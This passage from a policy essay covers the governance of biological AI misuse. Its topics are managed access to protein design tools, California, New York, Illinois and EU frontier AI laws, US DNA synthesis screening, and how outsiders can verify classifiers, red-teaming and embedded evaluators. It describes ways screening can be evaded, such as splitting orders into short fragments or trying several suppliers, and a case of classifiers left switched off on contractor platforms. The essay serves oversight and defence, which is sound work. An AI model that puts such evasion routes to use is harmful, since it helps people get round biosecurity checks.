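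A developer that keeps a model's weights private can refuse applicants, monitor how people use the tool and withdraw access if something goes wrong. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes stricter checks on users of riskier tools. Its second principle is to balance security against fair access for legitimate researchers. Jaime Yassif, a senior adviser at NTI, wants to apply managed access "in a targeted way to the most powerful models", which would leave most models unaffected.

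Researchers who can only send queries to a model cannot examine its inner workings, adapt it or confirm its results independently. One in five models in Epoch's survey would have been harder or impossible to make if its base model had been private. Vetting takes time and tends to favour people at well-known institutions in rich countries.

Feldman and colleagues propose reducing developers' work by having research institutions vouch for their own scientists, much as banks have to vet their customers. This is a sensible way to guard against impostors, but it would do less to stop a scientist whose institution supports the dangerous work. The applicants in Anthropic's chikungunya case planned to do experiments at a military institute, which would presumably have vouched for them.

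There is little direct evidence on how well managed access to design tools works. Other protein-design tools have open weights, so a rejected applicant may be able to use one of those instead. General-purpose AI might also help people replicate restricted tools or get around their safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Managed access therefore probably delays the spread of an ability that only one or two groups have, but delays it less once others publish something comparable.

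Small groups can also restrict what they share. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) kept its code and data private and offered them to suitable applicants after a review. This costs far less than running a public service, but the authors have to judge each applicant themselves, and other scientists cannot check the work until they are approved.

### Open release without safeguards

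Most developers who publish a tool without safeguards follow the normal practice of their field. The signatories of the 2024 commitments credit open software with "rapid innovation and broad collaboration". Other scientists can find an open tool's mistakes or adapt it to a disease that no company has a reason to study. Of the three approaches, this one hinders legitimate research the least.

Its defenders also have an answer on safety. The signatories point out that a designed protein cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes it, so the best place for a check is the company that supplies the DNA. The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* calls for universal screening and logging of synthetic DNA. This argument has merit, but it makes the safety of every open tool depend on checks that the tool's developer does not run and cannot enforce.

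Zakaria notes that nobody can reverse an open release. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that monitoring, screening and revoking access all depend on the developer still controlling the model, so publishing the weights gives up all three. The review also suggests that many developers publish weights by default, without assessing the risk.

### Why the promise has to apply before release

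A company with a chatbot can change the rules after seeing how people use it, as Anthropic did when it decided to vet users of its most advanced biological capabilities. The maker of a design tool can move from managed access to open weights at any time but cannot go back. Once the weights are public, the maker cannot keep a promise to restrict the tool "if it proves dangerous" and can at most withhold the next version. The developer therefore has to test whether the tool meets the trigger before releasing the weights.

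A rough calculation, again with invented figures, shows when a delay is worthwhile. Suppose that keeping a tool under managed access for a year while experts test it costs research worth $5 million, and that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the tool has an undiscovered ability which would cause $10 billion in expected losses if the weights were public. Tests that were certain to find the ability would save $10 million on average (0.001 × $10 billion), so the delay would be worthwhile. Tests that had a 50% chance of finding it would save $5 million on average, which would only cover the cost of the delay. A delay without any tests would save almost nothing.

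The case for waiting is strongest for a model that others will build on, because everything derived from it inherits its weaknesses. The case is much weaker if an equally capable tool is already public. Releasing a tool in stages can reduce the drawbacks of waiting. For example, a developer can publish the paper first, then offer supervised access, and publish the weights only if the tests find no serious problem.

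RAND recommends assessing tools before development as well as before deployment. A group that intends to publish its model's weights should decide which pathogen data to use before it starts training. Otherwise, it may end up with a model it has promised not to share.

### Tests before release

Most research groups would need help with such an assessment. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes plans for an online calculator. Developers would enter a model's characteristics and their release plans, and would receive a risk estimate and suggestions for voluntary safeguards. This would suit a laboratory with no safety staff, though the result would depend on what the developer knew and chose to enter. RAND says the calculator will not serve as a safety certificate.

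Testing the model itself is harder. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that a model can pass some sequence-based tests by picking up simple statistical patterns, such as the proportions of DNA letters, without having any biological ability. A high score could then lead a developer to restrict a harmless tool. A developer could also fail to restrict a dangerous one, because a computer test can miss an ability that would appear only in a laboratory. Testing in a laboratory, however, could create the hazard that the test was meant to rule out.

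The 2024 signatories raised the related problem that tests can produce "roadmaps for misuse". A developer that finds a dangerous ability may therefore have good reason not to publish the details. Other scientists then have to take its word that the restriction was necessary, even though their field expects researchers to show their evidence.

### Tiered access to data

Controls on data would act earlier and would not depend on a promise from every laboratory. Under a tiered system, most biological data would remain open, and only vetted researchers could obtain the records most useful for making a pathogen more dangerous. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) discusses both a policy article in *Science* on governing biological data and NTI's proposal for governing the tools. If data is the main constraint on biological AI, as Epoch believes, restricting a small part of it could limit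 many future models at once. Guerra's assessment also supports controls on data. Pharmaceutical companies already keep much of their data private, and she is more concerned about open data and tools, including those from universities.

This approach can only work for data that is not yet public, since published data is as hard to recall as published weights. It could also slow the response to an outbreak. In Epoch's survey, 38 models used GISAID, a collection of influenza and coronavirus sequences that is mainly useful for research on pathogens. Making pathogen researchers wait for approval to use such data in the first weeks of an epidemic could do considerable harm.

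Many scientists are wary of the direction of these proposals. The 2024 signatories wrote that risks should "never be overstated or used as an unjustified excuse to limit open science". Members of Rosetta Commons (2025) began their comments on safety rules for biological and chemical models by describing the practical improvements they expected from protein design. Their concern is justified where a rule would apply to everyone, because most of the burden would fall on groups whose tools pose no unusual danger.

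It has less force against a brief initial screening followed by thorough tests of the few tools that raise concern. The 13 tools RAND rated red are about 1 percent of those it found. There may be others among the thousand or so it did not examine closely, and screening before release would be a low-effort way to find them.

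## Laws on frontier AI and gene synthesis

AI developers and protein designers made their promises about biological misuse voluntarily, so a company that broke one risked little beyond its reputation. Lawmakers have since made some of these promises partly binding. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The protein designers promised in 2024 to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders, and the US government requires the same of the life scientists it funds.

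### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Biological design tools are outside the law because the largest in Epoch's survey used about a hundredth of that computation and most are too specialised to count as general-purpose models.

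A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. In biology, catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will give expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon, and so contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The state decides how large a disaster the framework must address, but the company decides how capable a model must be before stronger safeguards apply, because it only has to describe the thresholds it uses. Two companies could therefore reach different conclusions about whether the same model needs stronger safeguards, and both would comply.

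SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already public in substantially similar form, but only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model. A developer arguing that its model's answers add no risk can therefore cite a textbook but not a rival's chatbot. This removes one of the shifting baselines that make marginal risk hard to measure. However, SB 53 doesn't stop a company from writing a clause into its framework that lets it relax a safeguard because of a rival, and a company that used such a clause would still be following its framework.

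A company may also change the framework at any time. After a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define this term (DLA Piper, 2025), so a company that regarded a reworded threshold as a clarification, as Anthropic did with its revision of May 2026, might conclude that it did not have to publish a justification. The 30 days appear to run from the change, so the public could learn of a weaker safeguard weeks after the company adopted it. The law also does not make clear whether the old or the new text binds the company until publication.

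The law doesn't require an official to approve a change, and it sets no standard for the company's justification. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which dropped the general duty to pause, would easily have satisfied such a rule because the company published the new text and its reasons together. A company may also redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety. For biology, those redactions could cover much of what an outsider would need to judge a threshold.

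SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to publish or submit a required document, report a serious incident, or follow its own framework. It also penalises materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue even for the smallest company with these duties. Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties.

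The penalty for not following the framework gives a company a way to bind itself. The framework must describe how the company updates it, so that procedure is enforceable too. If a developer's framework promised 90 days' notice before weakening any biological safeguard, skipping the notice would be a violation. The promise would also have to require notice before its own removal, or the company could delete it first and then weaken the safeguard without notice.

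Companies have a reason to write the legal document cautiously and keep bolder promises elsewhere. For example, OpenAI's duty to halt development at the Critical level is in its older policy but not in the framework it wrote for legal purposes. The attorney general might argue that the older policy also counts as a framework, because SB 53 defines the term broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The attorney general might also argue that breaking a promise in that policy makes the company's public statements misleading. Neither argument is certain to succeed, especially because the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

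Employees who assess or manage these risks can report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to public health, to the attorney general or a federal authority, and the company may not retaliate. This protection could matter a great deal for biological thresholds, because staff may be the only people who know that a company changed a definition after seeing a test result. But weakening a promise is not in itself a violation, so an employee who reported it would need reasonable cause to believe that it created such a danger.

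The duty to report incidents also leaves a gap, because biological misuse counts as an incident only once it has caused harm. The duty would not have covered the dangerous ChatGPT answers that the Wall Street Journal described.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same framework as SB 53 and defines catastrophic risk the same way (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). As under SB 53, developers set their own thresholds and have 30 days to publish and justify a revised framework (Bloomberg Government, *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*).

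The main difference is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will enforce parts of the law alongside the attorney general. The office may also adopt rules to implement the law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. It could perhaps use that power to define which changes are material, a question California left open.

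Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as closely tracking the other two laws. SB 315 adds an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A California State Assembly committee had proposed starting audits in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but California's enacted law does not require them.

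Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from transparency to verification. The audit should make it harder for a company to claim safeguards it doesn't have. But it concerns compliance, so an auditor who thought a biological threshold was far too high would have no obvious power to change it. If the company had rewritten the threshold since the last audit, the auditor would presumably check against the new version.

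The European Union's AI Act goes further, because its central duty applies regardless of what a company has promised. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. Providers can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission approved in 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duty also applies to companies that refuse.

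The code requires a provider to consider the risk that its model makes biological attacks easier, but lets the provider define its own risk tiers and decide what level of risk is acceptable. A provider that changes its framework must send the new version to the Commission's AI Office within five business days, with an explanation. The Commission could therefore object to a weakened biological safeguard even if the company had followed its own procedure. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

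| Law | Who sets the biological threshold? | May the company weaken its promise? | Who can object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The company | Yes, if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days | The attorney general, but only over a violation; certain employees have protection if they report one |
| New York, RAISE Act | The company | Yes, on much the same terms | The new state office and the attorney general |
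| Illinois, SB 315 | The company | Apparently yes, since the law follows the same model | An auditor can report non-compliance, and the attorney general can seek penalties |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The company, but it must consider biological weapons | Yes, but it must still mitigate the risk | The Commission, which can act on alerts from a scientific panel and complaints from businesses that build on the model |

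### How gene synthesis screening works

Under all four laws, the company decides when its biological safeguards must become stricter, but the US government has begun to set the standard for synthetic DNA.

Scientists usually order DNA online by sending a supplier the sequence they need. The supplier compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and then fills, delays or rejects the order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* gives the example of a researcher who copies the published code for a smallpox protein and orders it. Such an order doesn't require an AI model, so screening can stop some people who never encounter a chatbot's safeguards. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make DNA, and these machines have to do the screening themselves.

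Gene synthesis suppliers began screening orders voluntarily. Scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, and private groups developed screening software over the following years (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). In 2009 several companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to run common safeguards. In 2024 the White House required recipients of federal life-science funding to use suppliers that screen orders (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*), but it relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework and add means of enforcement.

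The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main provisions. Certified suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, using a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked. They must also confirm customers' identities, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.

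A federally funded researcher who buys elsewhere can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. A research university would probably fear these consequences much more than a large AI company fears a $1 million penalty.

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can buy from any supplier. Many large suppliers screen all customers anyway, but a firm that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. The policy does not take full effect until October 2027, and a later administration could revise it. NIST's work also depends on funding. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, welcomed the move from voluntary screening to verification but was unsure whether the money would arrive, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on *Science* coverage.

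Europe has relied mainly on voluntary screening. In 2024 Britain issued guidance asking suppliers to screen, but did not require them to. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member states must approve. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell in the United States.

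### The June 2026 letter and the bills in Congress

On 3 June 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies sent Congress a letter asking it to make screening compulsory for everyone. Quartz (2026) lists Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft AI's Mustafa Suleyman among the signatories, along with scientists, national security officials and executives of gene synthesis companies. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB, 2026) counted 69 signatories. Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organised the letter.

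The signatories wanted suppliers and makers of synthesis machines to check both sequences and customers, and suppliers to keep records of what they sold. Investigators could then use the records to trace a threat that had evaded the initial check, including one built from several orders that each looked harmless. The letter, published in full as GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), describes the evidence on present threats from AI as "genuinely mixed" and argues that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI.

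Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, observed that the chief executives wanted protection from a threat their own technology had helped create. They were also asking for a law whose costs would fall mostly on another industry. That doesn't make the request wrong, and some of that industry had asked for the same thing. Suppliers that screen currently compete against firms that save money by not screening, and a universal rule would end that disadvantage. A common safety standard might do the same for AI developers.

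In January, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had already introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would cover anyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, regardless of who funds the buyer. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules and would have to review them at least every two years. Auditors would place test orders at random intervals, and a supplier that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem. A company could owe up to $750,000 in damages. The bill would also set up a way for suppliers to detect an order split among several of them without revealing their customers' private information.

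Screening can inconvenience legitimate scientists, much as biological classifiers do. The bill therefore allows faster review for universities and other institutions with good records, and exempts clearly harmless products from customer checks.

A House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). By mid-November neither chamber's bill had become law. The letter had asked Congress to act "this session", but by then NTI hoped for a combined bill early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by that date lapse, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

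### Why screening matters for a model's own safeguards

Gene synthesis screening limits what people can obtain, even when a chatbot's safeguards have failed to limit what they learn. If screening stops many of the people a chatbot has helped, the chatbot's safeguards have less harm left to prevent. A RAND paper recommends several layers of this kind, and its lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios that they should reinforce one another.

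Screening could determine whether a company's safeguards are worthwhile. In the earlier calculation about switching, an unprotected model adds 12 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a catastrophe, and 80 percent of blocked misusers would switch to another model. Under those assumptions, the safeguards are worthwhile if the added risk exceeds 5 in 10,000. Screening that stopped half of the attempts would cut the added risk to 6 in 10,000, so the safeguards would still be just worthwhile. Screening that stopped three-quarters would cut it to 3 in 10,000, so they would no longer be worthwhile.

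Nobody knows what share of attempts screening would stop. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought that mandatory screening and protected models would together remove most of the added risk, but this does not show how much each would contribute. The two safeguards may also fail together, since a model that helps someone make a weapon might also help them evade screening. A developer could therefore relax its filters sooner for work that depends on a screened order than for advice on evading screening. It should not yet relax them based on a US policy that takes full effect in October 2027 and excludes private buyers.

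### What screening cannot catch

王 reports that Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, welcomed the November policy but warned that someone could order many fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the new rules cover only new benchtop machines. The government encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or replace the many older ones. She also pointed out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. The Soviet programme did its work without ordering any DNA. Customer checks, like vouching by institutions, would do little to stop a scientist whose employer supports the dangerous work.

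Screening has traditionally looked for sequences that resemble known dangers, so it could miss a sequence from an AI biological design tool that works in a similar way but looks different. The 2024 framework was due to switch from screening by resemblance to screening by function on 13 October 2026. Less than two weeks before that date, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that the government had not issued the guidance suppliers needed to make the change. The framework's replacement makes NIST responsible for maintaining the list of sequences of concern and the method for identifying them. But scientists cannot yet reliably predict what a new sequence will do, so suppliers could not comply with a rule that required them to do so.

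Foreign suppliers are another gap. ChinaTalk reports that China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers, and recommends raising the issue of screening in talks between the two governments. One careless supplier can be enough for a buyer who knows which one it is. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, therefore want policies that leave buyers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. Their organisation, the funder Sentinel Bio, proposes this as one of four goals for 2030. The others are that more than 80 percent of suppliers screen both orders and customers, that 90 percent recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and that legitimate customers can still buy DNA cheaply and easily.

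If 80 percent of suppliers screened orders and 90 percent of those recognised a particular dangerous order, a buyer who picked a supplier at random would fail 72 percent of the time. A buyer who could try five suppliers without consequences would have about an 81 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.72^5). If suppliers reported refusals, the first refusal could bring an investigation before the second attempt. Screening therefore depends heavily on suppliers reporting the orders they refuse and on somebody following up the reports.

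## How outsiders can check that a commitment is kept

An auditor can check a gene synthesis company by ordering a dangerous sequence and seeing whether the company fills the order. An AI developer's commitment on biological misuse is harder to check because checking it means answering four separate questions, and the developer can do well on one while failing another.

| Question | Evidence needed | Who holds it | What an outsider can see today |
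|---|---|---|---|
| Has the model reached the threshold? | Tests of the model without its safeguards, experts' assessments, trials with people | The company and any testers it invites | The company's summary and scores on public tests |
| Are the promised safeguards in place? | Records of which conversations passed through which safeguards, and of every exemption | The company | Its own description and the behaviour of its public products |
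| Do the safeguards work? | Results of sustained attacks, and the share of harmless requests blocked | The company, its paid testers and sometimes a government institute | Published summaries and whatever outsiders find by testing public products |
| Did the company follow its own procedure? | Dated approvals, drafts, minutes and staff complaints | The company | Publication dates and lists of changes |

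### Whether a model has reached the threshold

Outsiders get their clearest evidence from benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that are marked automatically. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, these are the only biological tests whose results are easy to compare between companies and over time. They made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological tests in the reports Epoch examined, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. But models quickly scored so high on the public benchmarks that the results are no longer very informative, and companies disclose too little about most of their other tests for outsiders to interpret them.

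McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed STREAM, a reporting standard to improve what developers disclose about chemical and biological benchmarks. A follow-up, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), applied it to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report included useful details that the other two lacked. At least some of the missing information was probably safe to publish, since a competitor had published the equivalent.

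Outsiders can check a company's reasoning. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed with Anthropic that the model probably had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold. But the reviewers noted that this finding depended heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. They also suspected that one automated test had given the model too small a budget to show its full ability, and asked Anthropic to raise the budget or show how the score changed with it.

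Anthropic gave outside testers an early version of Mythos 5.1 to assess other risks, but disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks. The reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's conclusion followed from its published evidence, but not whether that evidence was complete.

### Whether the safeguards are in place

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging.

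Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the conversations for harmful biology. It flagged 1,197, but all except 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, although the model could have missed dangerous conversations. Anthropic also corrected its February Risk Report, which had not covered these platforms, and now rates the risk at that time as low instead of very low.

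An outsider testing the public version of Claude during those eleven months could not have found the gap. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it, but the company also concluded that it was now more likely to have similar problems it did not know about. Outsiders would need access to the company's records to find them.

### GovAI's proposed standard

Developers and outside experts have no agreed way to judge whether biological safeguards work. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations:

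1. Report how safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, for each category of biological risk, along with the share of harmless requests they block.
2. Report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how the model performs when they do.
3. Assess each major way of offering a model separately, because its safeguards may differ between platforms and groups of customers.
4. Specify how safeguards must become stronger as biological uplift increases within a capability tier.
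5. Report how the company reassesses and updates its safeguards after new findings.
6. Create access programmes for vetted researchers as models become more capable in science.
7. Add other oversight if those programmes relax the restrictions on the model.

The false-alarm rate in the first recommendation matters because a filter could stop every harmful biology question by blocking all biology questions. The third recommendation might have exposed the gap on the contractor platforms, but only if Anthropic had counted those platforms as a major way of offering its models.

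The fourth would change company frameworks the most, because a single tier, such as OpenAI's High level, can cover some models that are far more dangerous than others. As an invented example, suppose one model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon by 2 percentage points, and its safeguards fail 10 percent of the time. The average remaining increase is 0.2 points. If a later model raises the chance by 10 points, its safeguards can fail only 2 percent of the time to keep the remaining risk the same.

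GovAI also outlines "safeguard levels", which would combine several results into one judgement of whether a deployment is adequate against a given type of attacker. A single level would be convenient for regulators, but strong results in some areas could offset a serious weakness in another and hide it. GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations focus largely on safeguards in the model itself and do not cover all the other layers, such as access controls and monitoring after release.

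### Which safeguards outsiders can test

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) divides safeguards into five kinds by function. It also classifies them by whether they operate in the model, in the system around it, or in society.

Capability limitation keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model, for example by filtering its training data. A tester can question the model about the missing subjects, but needs access to the weights to test whether further training would restore the knowledge. Behavioural alignment includes training a model to refuse harmful requests. Anyone with an account can test whether a product refuses, but may not be able to tell whether the refusal came from the model or a separate filter.

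Detection and intervention includes running classifiers and monitoring accounts over time. Outsiders can test a classifier by sending it requests, but only the company's records show whether staff followed up on a suspicious account. Access control determines who may use a model or one of its capabilities. An evaluator could check it by submitting fictitious applications with the company's permission and by reviewing a sample of real approvals. The fifth kind is help for defences outside the company, such as gene synthesis screening. A developer can document the help it gave, but the results depend mostly on others.

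Every Forum member's framework mentions refusal training and automated monitoring of user prompts and model outputs. Both are among the easiest safeguards for outsiders to test.

The Forum recommends several layers of safeguards that fail independently. If two layers each miss 10 percent of dangerous requests, and their failures are unrelated, only 1 percent of those requests will get past both. Testing each layer separately cannot show whether they fail independently. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, for example, one setting turned off both the classifiers and the logs that later monitoring needed.

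### Testing whether a classifier is "at least as robust"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company plans to keep classifiers "at least as robust" as its first ones. The company has since retrained its biology classifier, which now blocks far fewer harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the company verified the new version "would still generally trigger" for harmful biology and for research with both peaceful and dangerous uses. An outsider would need more than this to check the promise, because "generally" is not a measurement.

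For a convincing comparison, Anthropic would have to supply a working copy of the original classifier. An independent organisation would write harmful and harmless requests, keep them secret from the people who train the classifiers, and run both versions of the classifier on those requests with the same underlying model.

The testers would also have to decide what counts as harmful. Before retraining the classifier, Anthropic revised its rules to allow more benign uses. If testers scored the new version only by the new rules, anything the company had newly allowed would no longer count as a miss. They should also score it by the old rules and ask biologists whether the newly allowed content is harmless.

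Suppose the original classifier misses 2 percent of harmful requests, and the testers want to rule out a rate above 3 percent for the new one. If the two are equally good, an 80 percent chance of establishing this at the conventional 5 percent level requires roughly

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,400

harmful requests per classifier, by much the same method as for the laboratory trial of novices. A much smaller test would reveal little. A classifier that missed none of 100 requests could still have a true miss rate of about 3 percent.

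Fixed requests also do not show how the classifier handles an attacker who adapts. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes benchmarks from red-teaming, in which people attack a system and adjust to its responses. Teams with equal skill, time and rewards should attack the two versions without knowing which is which. The testers could then compare how much work each team needed to defeat the classifier and how useful the resulting answers were. Repeating old attacks would favour the new version, because Anthropic has probably trained it to stop them.

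Anthropic could publish the miss rates, the hours of testing and a general description of how the rules changed without revealing any test questions. But even a good result would not prove that the overall risk had stayed the same, because a more capable model needs a lower miss rate.

### Whether the company followed its procedure

Outsiders can easily check some procedural promises using public dates. Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report to describe the situation as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The August report covered the period to 15 July and appeared on 14 August, 30 days later.

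Outsiders cannot see whether executives considered the right evidence before approving a report, so Anthropic relies partly on its staff. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted version, and any staff member can report a suspected violation anonymously. The company also commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. That review does not judge the outcome, so Anthropic could pass it after making a serious mistake about a biological threshold. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 have much the same limitation.

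### Government tests, outside reviews and paid audits

Government institutes can combine technical skill with knowledge of weapons programmes that private testers may lack. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its work with the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the British AI Security Institute, which included testing its safeguards against biological misuse. The American institute also found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT agent. These results show that outside testing is useful, but OpenAI chose to take part and reported them itself.

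Governments still lack a dependable way to act on such tests. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that when Anthropic released Fable to the public, officials raised concerns about its safeguards through informal channels.

External reviewers of an Anthropic Risk Report can examine the company's reasoning as well as its models. Anthropic must give them a nearly complete text and ask for public comments within 30 days, including on whether its redactions conceal anything important. But it has to arrange a review only if the report covers a highly capable model and the redactions prevent outsiders from judging the conclusions. Since "highly capable" refers to AI research, a heavily redacted biological chapter would not by itself require a review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one, but according to The Next Web, it had not done so when the August report appeared.

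Anthropic has obtained some reviews voluntarily. In its May review of the February report's section on automated research, METR (2026) published two assessments, one of the text it had received and another that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR recommended that readers use the original assessment. Publishing both is good practice because readers can see what a company changed after criticism.

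A paid auditor can bring more staff and may face fewer doubts about cost. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, which works inside the company, and will pay it directly. The two companies already had a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. I think they are right, because an auditor with a profitable partnership would risk losing more than its audit fee if it wrote a critical report.

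### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei promised independent evaluators access to Anthropic similar to an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for such access, which is that testing a finished model comes too late for dangers that arise during development, and that many risks depend on a company's controls as well as on the model. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion. Biological misuse usually involves people using a released product, which outsiders can test, but the failure on the contractor platforms was the kind of problem an insider could have found.

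Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. The team's six members have office space, company equipment and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require certain narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly. METR has no access to customer data, so it probably could not check the conversations behind Anthropic's reports of scientists misusing Claude.

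The arrangement for biology is much weaker. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report, but has the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. Evaluators in that tier conduct narrowly defined investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their announced tasks concern models' alignment and OpenAI's ability to monitor them. None of these tasks is specifically about biology. Apollo will have six people working at OpenAI for four months. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to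 confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also criticised the terms in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships. As of late November, SecureBio appears to be the only evaluator in either programme with a publicly announced biological task.

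### Secrecy, dependence and the shortage of reviewers

Secrecy can keep dangerous details of a biological evaluation from attackers, but it can also hide a badly designed test. Epoch AI doubts that concern about dangerous information fully explains how little companies disclose.

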